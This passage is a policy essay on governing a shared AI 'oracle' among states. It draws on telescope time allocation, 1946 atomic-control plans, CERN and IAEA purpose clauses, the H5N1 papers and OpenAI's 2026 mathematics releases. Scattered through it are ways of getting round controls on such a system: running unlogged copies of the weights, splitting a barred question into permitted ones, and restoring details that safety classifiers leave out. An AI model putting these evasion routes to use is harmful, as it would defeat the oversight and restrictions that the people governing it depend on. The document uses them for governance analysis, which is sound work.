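A lottery favors members with more approved proposals. If B got 52 approved instead of 26, perhaps by submitting a reworded copy of each, its average would rise from 260 hours to 413, while C's would fall from 100 to 79. Limiting each member to 20 proposals would prevent this. But A and B would then submit 20 each and C its 10, making exactly 50, so there would be no need for a draw and the limit would in effect give each member a fixed share.

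Webb's managers already deal with mass applications, and proposals rose by about 24 per cent between the last two rounds. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn that the process is not a lottery and that the astronomers who submitted the most proposals in the 2026 round had none accepted. STScI disqualifies near-identical proposals and requires applicants to declare any use of generative AI. A body controlling the question-answerer would need similar rules from the start, because governments can afford to hire far more proposal writers than astronomers can.

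### Questions that reveal a state's plans

More than 500 people reviewed proposals for Webb's 2026 round, and ten competitors read each ALMA proposal. Astronomers can tolerate this because a rival who reads a good idea still needs telescope time to use it. But if a government asked an oracle how long its fuel would last under a naval blockade, the question would reveal to every reviewer what the government feared, even if the oracle never answered.

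Removing the government's name would not help much. Reviewers could probably identify the country from the ports and fuel stocks in the question, and the answer would be useless without those details. Somebody has to read a question to judge its merit, so merit ranking cannot work for a question that a government wants to keep from other members.

Neutral staff could review such questions, but they would become targets for every intelligence service in the consortium. A second AI system could read the questions and report only a score. Members would then have to trust whoever built and ran that system, and would struggle to challenge a bad score without revealing the question.

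Fixed shares avoid the problem, since a member can use its own hours without explaining why. Following EuroHPC's division, the consortium could give part of the time to members in fixed shares, for confidential questions, and award the rest by merit to people willing to let reviewers read their proposals. Most questions in crop science and medicine would fit in the merit-reviewed part. But if nobody may read the confidential questions, nobody can check that they follow a civilian-only rule.

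Even the open part would need a different rule on conflicts of interest. Hubble reviewers with minor conflicts leave the room, as Reid's *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (2014) explains. But a question about a new battery could affect industries in every member state, and if everyone with an interest left, no reviewers would remain. The consortium would have to keep interested reviewers and balance them against one another, as ALMA's panels once balanced regions. This prevents one state from dominating the panel, though two states could still trade favours.

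National law can also override merit. For Webb's latest round, proposals whose investigators all work in China, or in China and the United States, fall under an American restriction on bilateral work between NASA and Chinese institutions. According to R&D World, NASA says it has applied the restriction consistently since Congress introduced it in 2011. An oracle in one member's territory could be subject to similar laws unless its treaty gave the controlling body immunity from them.

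Mistakes in allocating an oracle's time would also do more harm. A poor decision about Webb may delay a discovery by a year, but it seldom endangers anyone. Even a careful committee could award oracle time to a harmless-looking proposal whose answers led to a weapon, so a high merit ranking could not count as permission to ask.

### Urgency and scarcity

A yearly round would be too slow for many government questions. STScI (2026) scheduled the latest Webb call for July 2026 and the first observations for July 2027, by which time an epidemic or a financial crisis could be over. If the consortium in the example reserved 5 per cent of its time for emergencies, as ALMA may, it would have 50 hours. That might be enough, but members would compete to control the reserve because an early answer during a crisis could be more useful than hundreds of hours afterwards.

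Conditional approvals like Webb's would leave less to the director's judgement. The members could agree, for example, that health agencies may ask a prepared set of questions as soon as a new virus reaches three countries. They would also have to decide who certifies that the condition has been met, preferably a body that none of them controls.

Astronomers ration time on the Webb telescope because only one exists and a year has only 8,760 hours. An oracle's owners could double the available time by running a second copy of it on more chips. Any shortage would therefore come from a refusal to buy chips, a safety limit on the number of questions, or a member's wish to keep others waiting. Only the safety limit would justify permanent rationing. In the other cases, the consortium could let members pay for extra capacity, although this would favour rich members unless they also paid for some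 of their partners' time.

A host that had the model weights could also bypass the official schedule by running a copy of the system in a second data centre. It could then ask as many questions as it liked, while the published accounts showed it using only its share. Unlike telescope committees, inspectors would have to account for every copy of the weights and for the chips able to run them.

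## Atomic energy and CERN: whether questions can be limited to civilian purposes

States would have to separate civilian knowledge from military knowledge to limit a shared oracle to civilian questions. American advisers tried to do this for atomic energy in 1946 and concluded that a promise to use it peacefully would offer little security, even if inspectors checked compliance.

### The line drawn in 1946

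The State Department asked five consultants how atomic energy could be controlled internationally. They visited the bomb factories and spent about seven weeks on the question. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) found that work on peaceful energy and work on bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". For example, a reactor makes plutonium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb.

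Many people at the time wanted nations to renounce the bomb and let international inspectors check that they had. The consultants began with the same idea but gave it up. Inspectors would have to work out what the owners of each plant intended and keep track of where scientists worked. A single enrichment plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want a job looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also miss new methods, because they wouldn't know to look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Worst of all, each country's suspicion that others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

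Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international authority should run every "dangerous" activity itself and leave the rest to nations and companies. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a mine is many steps away from a bomb. An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted. Radioactive tracers in medicine were the clearest case.

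This definition leaves out purpose by design. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine breaks the rule on the day it opens, so nobody has to wait to see how the ore is used. Barnard and colleagues compared such a mine to a red light.

The consultants could draw the line there because atomic energy depended on uranium. They admitted that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if people could get the energy from clay or iron. Even with uranium, part of the line was doubtful. The consultants classed some large power reactors as marginally safe if the fuel was "denatured", or mixed with another isotope to spoil it for bombs. A country that diverted this fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department (1946) released a statement by 12 scientists, including two of the consultants, who cautioned that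 denaturing could not remove the danger by itself. They wrote that it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay unless there was good reason to think that no plants for separating the isotopes existed.

The consultants expected the line to move as the science advanced, so they wanted the authority itself to do research, including on atomic explosives, so that it would recognize new dangers. The body controlling an oracle would have a similar need. Its staff could recognize an innocent-looking question about enzymes as a step towards a weapon only if they knew that such a weapon was possible. The quickest way to find out would be to ask the oracle. The body would then hold the answers that the rule was meant to prevent, and its most powerful members would have more to gain by taking control of it.

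### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, Baruch kept the international authority and the distinction between dangerous and safe activities. His main addition was a demand that the treaty fix penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate penalties.

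Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed such a penalty, so Baruch demanded that no veto should protect a country that broke the agreement. He argued that breakout would leave little time for debate. A country that started from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need 12 months or less.

The delegates applauded the speech, but Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any weakening of the veto. He proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and that committees work out how to enforce the ban. Baruch had offered to stop making bombs only after a system of control was operating. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage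 first, which was the bomb for the United States and the secrecy that hid its postwar weakness for the Soviet Union.

On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report, which was based largely on the American plan. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949.

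Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Another also blames secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics. Baruch's veto clause gave the Soviet government a respectable reason to refuse, but it may not have been the decisive one. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A country that built the first superintelligent oracle and offered to share it once controls were working would probably meet the same suspicion.

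### Three purpose clauses in practice

The organizations that governments founded in the following decades relied on clauses about purpose instead of owning all the dangerous activities in their fields.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* provides that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and, in the same sentence, requires it to make its results public. The ban on military work applies to CERN's own work but not to what other people do with the knowledge, as a visit from Iraq illustrates.

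In 1979 an Iraqi engineer came to CERN and asked a physicist how his team had built a large magnet for an experiment called NA10. According to a 1995 newspaper article reprinted in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008), the engineer was sent by Jafar Dhia Jafar, the head of Iraq's bomb programme. Jafar had worked at Imperial College London and published 12 papers on research at Birmingham and CERN. A machine called a calutron uses strong magnets to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The United States used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb, and inspectors found calutrons in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

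CERN does not seem to have broken its convention. The physicist told the newspaper that everything he explained was already in the scientific literature, and Iraq eventually chose a different magnet design. The story comes mainly from him, speaking anonymously, and from his colleague André Gsponer, who left CERN to campaign on the subject, so it is weak evidence that the visit helped Iraq much. It is better evidence that a military question can look civilian. The visiting scientist asked about a civilian magnet in a civilian laboratory, and a committee applying the same convention would have had no reason to refuse.

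The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody later uses its assistance "to further any military purpose". The agency can attempt this because inspectors can weigh nuclear material and weigh it again a year later. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the basis for most of its inspections today, aims only to keep material out of nuclear explosives. Under the standard agreements, a country may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a military submarine. Australia and Brazil, which both plan such submarines, have been negotiating the first such arrangements with the agency. So even in the field with the best inspectors, the restriction on "any military purpose" has in practice been narrowed to a ban on particular devices.

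The European Space Agency (ESA) shows how the meaning of a clause can change while its words stay the same. Its 1975 convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", and space lawyers have long disagreed about whether "peaceful" means non-military or only non-aggressive. ESA's members moved towards the looser reading, without having to amend the convention, as they came to want satellites for their own security. In November 2025, during the war in Ukraine, they backed a programme called European Resilience from Space, which is to serve both defence and civilian users. The members of an oracle consortium could reinterpret "peaceful" in the same way as soon as enough of them felt threatened. CERN's wording would be harder to reinterpret, but CERN has also found it easier to comply because armies have little use for most particle physics.

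### Four ways to define a forbidden question

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials found only in some parts of the world. Questions have no equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but counting them shows only how much computing a country does, and the same chip can be used for work on vaccines or missiles. A civilian-only rule for an oracle must therefore be based on the question, the person asking it, or the likely results.

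- A subject rule lists forbidden topics, such as warheads or troop movements. It resembles the 1946 list of dangerous activities.
- A purpose rule bars any question that the asker wants answered for a military end. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons use a version of this, the general purpose criterion, which prohibits every germ or poison except those that people hold for permitted purposes. Chlorine is legal for purifying water and illegal for filling shells.
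- An identity rule bars certain askers, such as defence ministries, spy agencies and arms companies.
- A consequence rule bars a question if its answer would foreseeably do serious military harm, regardless of who asks or why.

Four questions show how differently these rules work. A member might ask how to make a room-temperature superconductor, how much wheat each country will harvest next year, whether there is a faster way to factor large numbers, or how a rival would respond to sanctions.

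| Question | Subject | Purpose | Identity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | Allowed | Allowed for power lines, barred for weapons | Allowed from a university | Probably allowed |
| Wheat harvest | Allowed | Allowed for famine relief, barred for planning a blockade | Allowed from a farm ministry | Allowed if everyone sees the answer |
| Factoring | Barred only if the list includes codes | Allowed for testing one's own security, barred for spying | Allowed from a university, barred from a spy agency | Barred until new codes are in use |
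| Sanctions | Barred only if the list includes foreign policy | Allowed if the aim is to avoid a war | Allowed from a foreign ministry | Disputed |

The superconductor question passes nearly every test, and it probably should. A material that carries electricity without loss could save a lot of energy. It might also make powerful magnets cheap to run, including the kind that Iraq wanted in 1979. No rule can separate these uses, because the same recipe serves both. The members could only decide whether the benefits are worth the risk and, if so, share the recipe widely enough that nobody gains a lead from it.

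The danger of a wheat forecast depends on who learns it first. A relief agency could use it to store grain before a shortage. A hostile government could use it to time a blockade for the month when it would hurt most, and a trader could buy up the harvest. If the controlling body publishes the forecast, the country facing the shortage can prepare as well. A rule about who sees answers would therefore prevent more harm here than a rule about what members may ask.

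Much of the encryption on the internet is secure only because nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. Anyone with a faster method could read messages protected this way, including old ones that an intelligence service had recorded. A question about factoring looks like pure mathematics, so a subject rule would catch it only if the rule explicitly named codes, and it would then also stop engineers who wanted to find weaknesses before a criminal did. The consequence rule does better because it would let the body delay the answer until members had switched to encryption that does not rely on factoring, though the recorded messages would remain exposed.

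The question about sanctions has no technical content. A foreign ministry might ask this question to find a way of putting pressure on a rival without provoking a war, or to learn how far it could go before the rival fought back. Both motives could be present in the same meeting. If the rival belonged to the consortium, its representatives would also vote on whether others could ask how it was likely to behave. They would see the answer as a weapon, even though the government asking for it would consider it part of diplomacy.

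The purpose rule works less well for an oracle than for chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows poisons only in types and amounts that fit a permitted purpose, so a government with tonnes of nerve agent cannot credibly claim it is for medical research. Inspectors can infer the purpose from the quantity. An answer has no quantity, because the same copy can be used by an army or a laboratory. The nearest substitute is the level of detail requested, and a committee could check whether it exceeds what the stated purpose requires. For example, a relief agency needs to know that a country will be short of grain, but it rarely needs a list of the bridges used to carry grain to army bases.

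The identity rule is the easiest of the four to check, but also the easiest to evade, because a defence ministry can ask a university to submit the question. An identity rule based on employers would have admitted Jafar for as long as he worked at Imperial College. The consequence rule comes closest to what the members care about, but somebody has to predict the consequences of an answer that nobody has read. For questions beyond human knowledge, the oracle itself might be the only competent judge. None of the four rules would stop a member from splitting a barred question into several permitted ones.

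### How AI developers draw the line

Companies that sell access to AI models already screen questions like these, and they combine subject rules with identity rules. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and apply a subject rule with a short list: they block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also planned to exempt vetted customers who do legitimate work in those fields, which would add an identity rule.

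OpenAI changed its method with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to comply or refuse according to how harmful a request appeared, which it said worked badly for dual-use questions. In its example, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework might be preparing a display or a bomb. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own answer, so that it could give general information and leave out the details most useful for causing harm. This is a consequence rule, applied by adjusting the level of detail. It is also a form of denaturing and has the same weakness, since a knowledgeable user may be able to restore what the model left out.

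These safeguards address catastrophic weapons and crime, and neither company uses them to enforce a civilian-only rule. OpenAI's usage policy barred "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed that phrase to allow some national-security work, such as cyber defence. It kept narrower bans on developing weapons and harming people. ESA's members had similar reasons for their looser reading of "peaceful". A developer can change its policy quickly and decides alone what counts as harm, whereas the governments in a consortium would have to agree on these decisions while regarding one another as the threat.

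### The case for a partial rule

A rule limiting questions to civilian purposes can settle the easy cases even if it misses the hard ones. Some questions have almost no civilian use, such as where a rival's submarines are, how to make a warhead smaller, or which power stations to bomb first. A short list of banned questions would work like the ban on private uranium mines. Asking for submarine positions would itself break the rule, so nobody would need to prove what the member intended. Technicians could refuse the question without judging a government's motives, and a small member could object without accusing a large one of lying.

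The list would also reduce the fear that Barnard and colleagues consider central to the problem. If each government expects its rivals to ask for war plans, it has to ask for its own. A rule that prevented only the most direct military questions would remove the most urgent reason to ask for them, and it would barely limit what doctors, farmers and engineers could ask.

For the less obvious questions, some screening may be better than none. Suppose members submit 10,000 questions a year, of which 100 are military, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the military questions but also flag 5 per cent of the civilian ones. They would miss 10 military questions and flag 585 questions in total, of which 495, or about 85 per cent, would be civilian. Reviewing the flagged questions a second time would be manageable, though members would resent the delays.

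Whether ten is acceptable depends on the questions. If each answer would improve an army's logistics a little, refusing the other 90 prevents nine tenths of the harm. But if one of the ten answers reveals how to disable every rival's nuclear forces, the 90 refusals hardly matter. The rule is therefore most useful where military advantage builds up slowly from many answers. The few subjects in which a single answer could decide a war need stricter treatment, such as a ban that applies to every asker and every purpose.

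The strongest objection to a partial rule is that members might trust it too much. A government that believed its rivals were asking only civilian questions might neglect its defences, and the rule would then help whichever member was best at disguising its questions. Barnard and colleagues addressed a similar worry by requiring that their plan leave every nation relatively secure if it collapsed. Before signing, the members of an oracle consortium could apply the same test by asking how badly off they would be if one of them broke the rule from the first day.

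## Genome data, influenza papers and AI mathematics: publishing answers or keeping them confidential

A civilian-only rule limits what members may ask a shared oracle. The controlling body must also decide who reads the answers. It could publish every answer, or give each one only to the member that asked.

Publishing an answer removes the asker's private advantage and lets outsiders check it for mistakes. It also gives dangerous knowledge to everyone and discourages a government from asking where its own defences are weak. Confidentiality makes such questions safer to ask and limits the spread of dangerous answers, but it hides favouritism, broken rules and errors. Scientists and international officials have dealt with most of these effects on a smaller scale.

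### Genes, particles and galaxies

In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda. They agreed that laboratories should put sequences longer than about 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. Under these Bermuda Principles, a laboratory could not withhold its data while it wrote a paper or applied for patents.

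The economist Heidi Williams studied the effects of restricting access to genome data in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). The company Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did, and used contracts to restrict copying and charge for commercial use. Its control of a gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, within about two years. Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended. She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they were free, which suggests that the gap did not arise only because Celera's genes were less interesting to begin with.

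The study shows the value of open access, but it doesn't show whether a one-day deadline worked better than a six-month one would have. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, Williams found that patents on human genes had no measurable effect on follow-up research, possibly because a patent has to disclose what it covers. If so, a member that owned the rights to an oracle's answer might do less harm than one that hid it.

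The laboratories that produced the genome sequences worried that others would write the main papers first. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, scientists and funders agreed to keep releasing the data rapidly but asked users to let the laboratories publish the first full analysis. Scientists often respect such a request because they have reputations to protect, but a government that read a rival's answer would be unlikely to wait before acting on it.

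CERN has a stricter duty to publish its findings than to release the data behind them. In 2020, the collaborations running the large experiments at CERN's main collider agreed to begin releasing research data about five years after collecting it, so that the teams that built the detectors can study it first. An oracle's host could similarly publish every answer but keep the machine's reasoning confidential, though the reasoning might be more valuable than the answers.

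Astronomers who win time on a space telescope usually get exclusive access to their observations for a while, often 12 months on Webb. Otherwise, a larger team could take the data and publish first. Some of Webb's first observations, in July 2022, had no exclusive period. Astronomers posted papers within days, and some had to revise their claims about distant galaxies when the telescope's calibration changed. Exclusive access gives astronomers time to be careful, and a year's delay does no harm because galaxies don't react to what astronomers learn. But anyone who had exclusive access to a new code-breaking method for a year would have enough time for a breakout.

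### The influenza papers

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. In December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

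The board reversed itself in March 2012, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks more clearly, and Fouchier's made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died from it. The board had also received a confidential briefing, and it accepted that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Countries that supplied virus samples also expected to see the results.

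Another reason was that nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details privately to health officials and selected scientists, as the board had wanted. Export-control law made it hard to send the details abroad, and freedom-of-information law made it hard for the US government to keep them secret. An oracle consortium that expects to withhold some answers should therefore set up a system for sharing them privately before the first dangerous answer arrives.

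Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the speakers and agenda in March had favoured publication. The National Institutes of Health had funded both teams and ran the board's office. His complaint doesn't prove that the board decided wrongly, but an oracle's host could similarly influence a committee by choosing which experts it hears.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) helps explain why withholding details was of limited use. He defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a virus's genetic sequence, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, so other laboratories already knew that such a virus was possible, and the board could contain only the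 data hazard.

An oracle would create both hazards. If it reported that a cheap way to enrich uranium existed, and the controlling body published only that fact, every government would know what to look for.

### Reports on a country's own weaknesses

IMF staff visit most member countries every year and report on their economies. These reports were confidential until the late 1990s. The IMF began publishing them on a trial basis in 1999, and since 2004 it has published them by default unless the government objects. Most reports are now published, though governments may ask the IMF to delete passages that could disturb markets.

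Critics of publication expected officials to become less frank with IMF staff, and the staff to write more blandly. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found some support for this in *The Role of the IMF as Trusted Advisor* (2013), which describes officials who hesitated to raise sensitive matters because they were unsure who would learn of them. The office's 2011 study of the financial crisis found that staff had censored themselves, especially about the largest economies. Publication may have contributed to this, but so may fear of offending powerful members, which would have existed without publication.

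This evidence comes largely from interviews, and nobody can compare a published report with the franker one that the staff might have written in secret. Rachel Glennerster and Yongseok Shin found in *Does Transparency Pay?* (2008) that borrowing costs fell for countries that published IMF reports and better economic data. Publication seems to have made the reports somewhat less candid, but not useless.

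The loss could be greater with an oracle. A finance minister cannot refuse the IMF's yearly visit, but a government can decide not to ask the oracle which of the country's banks would fail first. It might leave a dangerous weakness unrepaired while a rival secretly found it using its own system.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In 2026 OpenAI owned a powerful question-answering system, asked the questions and decided when others could read the answers. It said in September that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in mathematics, but did not identify them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. It released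 summaries of some of the model's reasoning but withheld the prompts and the model's name.

Outsiders could not tell from this what else OpenAI knew. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wanted it to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve. Others suspected that the model had generated some of the questions itself, because they were so specialized or contradicted what experts believed. An oracle's controlling body would also have to log questions that the oracle generated itself, or a host could gain answers that no member had officially requested.

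OpenAI had taken outside advice. It approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which says it has no power to make decisions at any company. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which followed a survey answered by more than 600 mathematicians, recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible, in repositories that no AI company controls. It also recommends that they disclose the prompts, the cost of the computation, how they chose their problems and how many comparable ones they failed to solve. The group would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other people cannot use.

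OpenAI followed only part of this advice. It put the manuscripts in its own repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. An oracle's owner could likewise follow only part of its advisers' advice, unless the charter gave the advisers the right to release answers themselves.

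Publication exposed mistakes quickly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a calculation, and it revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the wrong sign, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it. If OpenAI is right, the episode is weaker evidence for the value of outside checking.

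About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. People had to check the others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and saw that only one had a Lean proof. A superintelligent oracle could produce answers much faster. Publication would then give every member the same files, but the member with the most experts and the best AI models would understand them first.

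Even a Lean proof leaves something to check. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. Outsiders could discover the mismatch because they had both the code and the paper. Outside readers would matter even more for answers about economics or a rival's intentions, which have no equivalent of Lean.

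Later in October, OpenAI tried three methods at once. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI published a mathematical result directly, published a computer-science result while a group of experts worked on explaining it, and gave a physics result only to another group, which would decide whether to release it. The secrecy had little to do with danger, since the physics proof, about the equations for three of the four known forces, had little practical use, while the published computer-science result could lead to faster algorithms in many fields.

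### Delayed release

Delaying publication gives the asker time to repair a weakness before the world reads about it. Suppose an oracle finds a flaw in a member's electricity grid that takes six months to fix. Publishing the answer after 12 months would do that member little harm, and outsiders could still check it. But a flaw in the member's submarines might take ten years to fix, so the same rule would deter it from asking about them.

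The Yang–Mills proof in physics shows how hard it is to decide how long to delay publication. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which dates the model's written proof to 9 September. The company announced the proof on 26 October and gave it to five physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the physicists declared themselves satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. They released it on 25 November, 77 days after the model produced it.

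In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defended the check. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish its claim, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. They still favoured a short, fixed delay, but concluded that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. They would release everything they received until physicists had discussed the matter openly.

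The physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the delay had let OpenAI's claims stand while nobody outside the group could challenge them. He considers some of those claims false. His criticism applies to announcing a result while withholding the evidence, which OpenAI could have avoided by staying silent until the physicists finished. The members of an oracle consortium would need a rule against announcing an answer before others can read it. Otherwise a government could announce that the oracle had confirmed its missile defences would work, and frighten its rivals for months before anyone could check the answer.

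Under delayed release, members must trust whoever stores the answers and whoever can extend the delay. A powerful member could cite national security each time the release date approached and remain the only one using the answer. The charter could make release automatic unless a large majority of the other members voted to postpone it. The powerful member could still pressure them, but it would have to win a new vote for each postponement.

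### Publishing questions but not answers

If the controlling body published each question, outsiders could see whether a member was asking about crops or missiles. But they could not check the answers, and they might learn more from the question than the asker wanted. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the harm done by directing people towards something useful to them.

Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour of someone's work on a problem can set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denied. *Getting Access* reports second-hand that a physics workshop closed some sessions to AI companies because participants feared the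 companies would use their ideas.

A member with its own powerful AI could exploit published questions by answering them itself. It could also flood the list with decoys or disguise its own questions, perhaps by describing work on a missile casing as a study of heat-resistant materials. Members would have to trust the officials who summarized the questions, and only someone who had read the original questions could check the summaries.

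### A sealed record

The controlling body could instead keep every question and answer confidential but store a complete record for later inspection. The US Federal Reserve similarly publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), found that once officials knew the transcripts would be published, the less experienced ones prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. So even delayed disclosure may change what people are willing to say or ask.

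Cryptography can reveal whether anyone has later changed the record. When the oracle answers, a program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the question, the answer and a long random number. The controlling body publishes the hash and seals the rest. When it opens the file years later, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published hash. If someone has changed even one letter, the two will almost certainly differ. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses at a short answer, such as "yes", against the hash.

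A hash cannot reveal a question that nobody recorded, so members would have to trust the people who control the logging equipment. A host could also run an unrecorded copy of the oracle elsewhere. If inspectors opened a random 10 per cent of the files early, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20 forbidden questions, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a forbidden question if there was just one. A powerful member could therefore ask the one question that mattered most and expect to keep the answer secret until the record opened, when the member might be too strong to punish.

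### Release to members only

Sharing each answer with all members would remove the asker's advantage within the consortium while keeping dangerous details from criminals and the public. The members would have to trust one another's security services. If each of nine governments had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 37 per cent.

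They would also lose the help of outside critics. The five physicists found real faults in the Yang–Mills material, but outsiders could not test their judgement until they released it. In a consortium, small members might have nobody able to examine a difficult answer and so rely on the strongest member's experts. That member could recommend a bad economic policy and cite the oracle in support, knowing that the others could not easily tell whether its interpretation of the answer was misleading. It could also threaten to exclude a member that voted against it. If answers were confidential, an excluded member would lose access to everyone's answers as well as the right to ask questions.

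A consortium would probably need different publication rules for different kinds of answers. It could publish harvest forecasts at once and keep a government's questions about its own power grid in a sealed record. Members should choose the rule before they see an answer, because afterwards the member that gained most from secrecy would argue for it. But they could not always know in advance which answers would be dangerous, so the controlling body would also need the power to withhold an answer in an emergency. Neither the asker nor the host should be able to use that power alone, and it should lapse after a fixed period unless the other members vote to renew it.

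## North Korea, Britain and the centrifuge consortium: what remains with those who leave

A government that leaves a consortium keeps every answer it has read, whatever the rules on publication. Most treaties allow their members to leave. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Since the state itself makes that judgment, in practice it need only give notice and wait for the notice period to end.

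North Korea used the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The United States shut Britain out of their wartime nuclear partnership, and Pakistan obtained the centrifuge designs of a European consortium it had never belonged to. All three countries went on to test nuclear weapons.

### Withdrawal on one day's notice

North Korea gave one day's notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although Article X requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

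North Korea's nuclear programme was older than its membership of the NPT. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* traces the programme to a complex that North Korea built at Yongbyon with Soviet help from the late 1950s. In 1979 North Korea began building a small reactor there on its own. It joined the NPT in December 1985, started the reactor in 1986 and soon began work on a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. Most of the foreign help that mattered for a bomb therefore came before it joined. As a party to the treaty, it received technical assistance from the IAEA until 1994. That year the United States promised it fuel oil and modern power reactors if it froze its own plants. Builders poured the first concrete for those reactors in August 2002 but never finished them.

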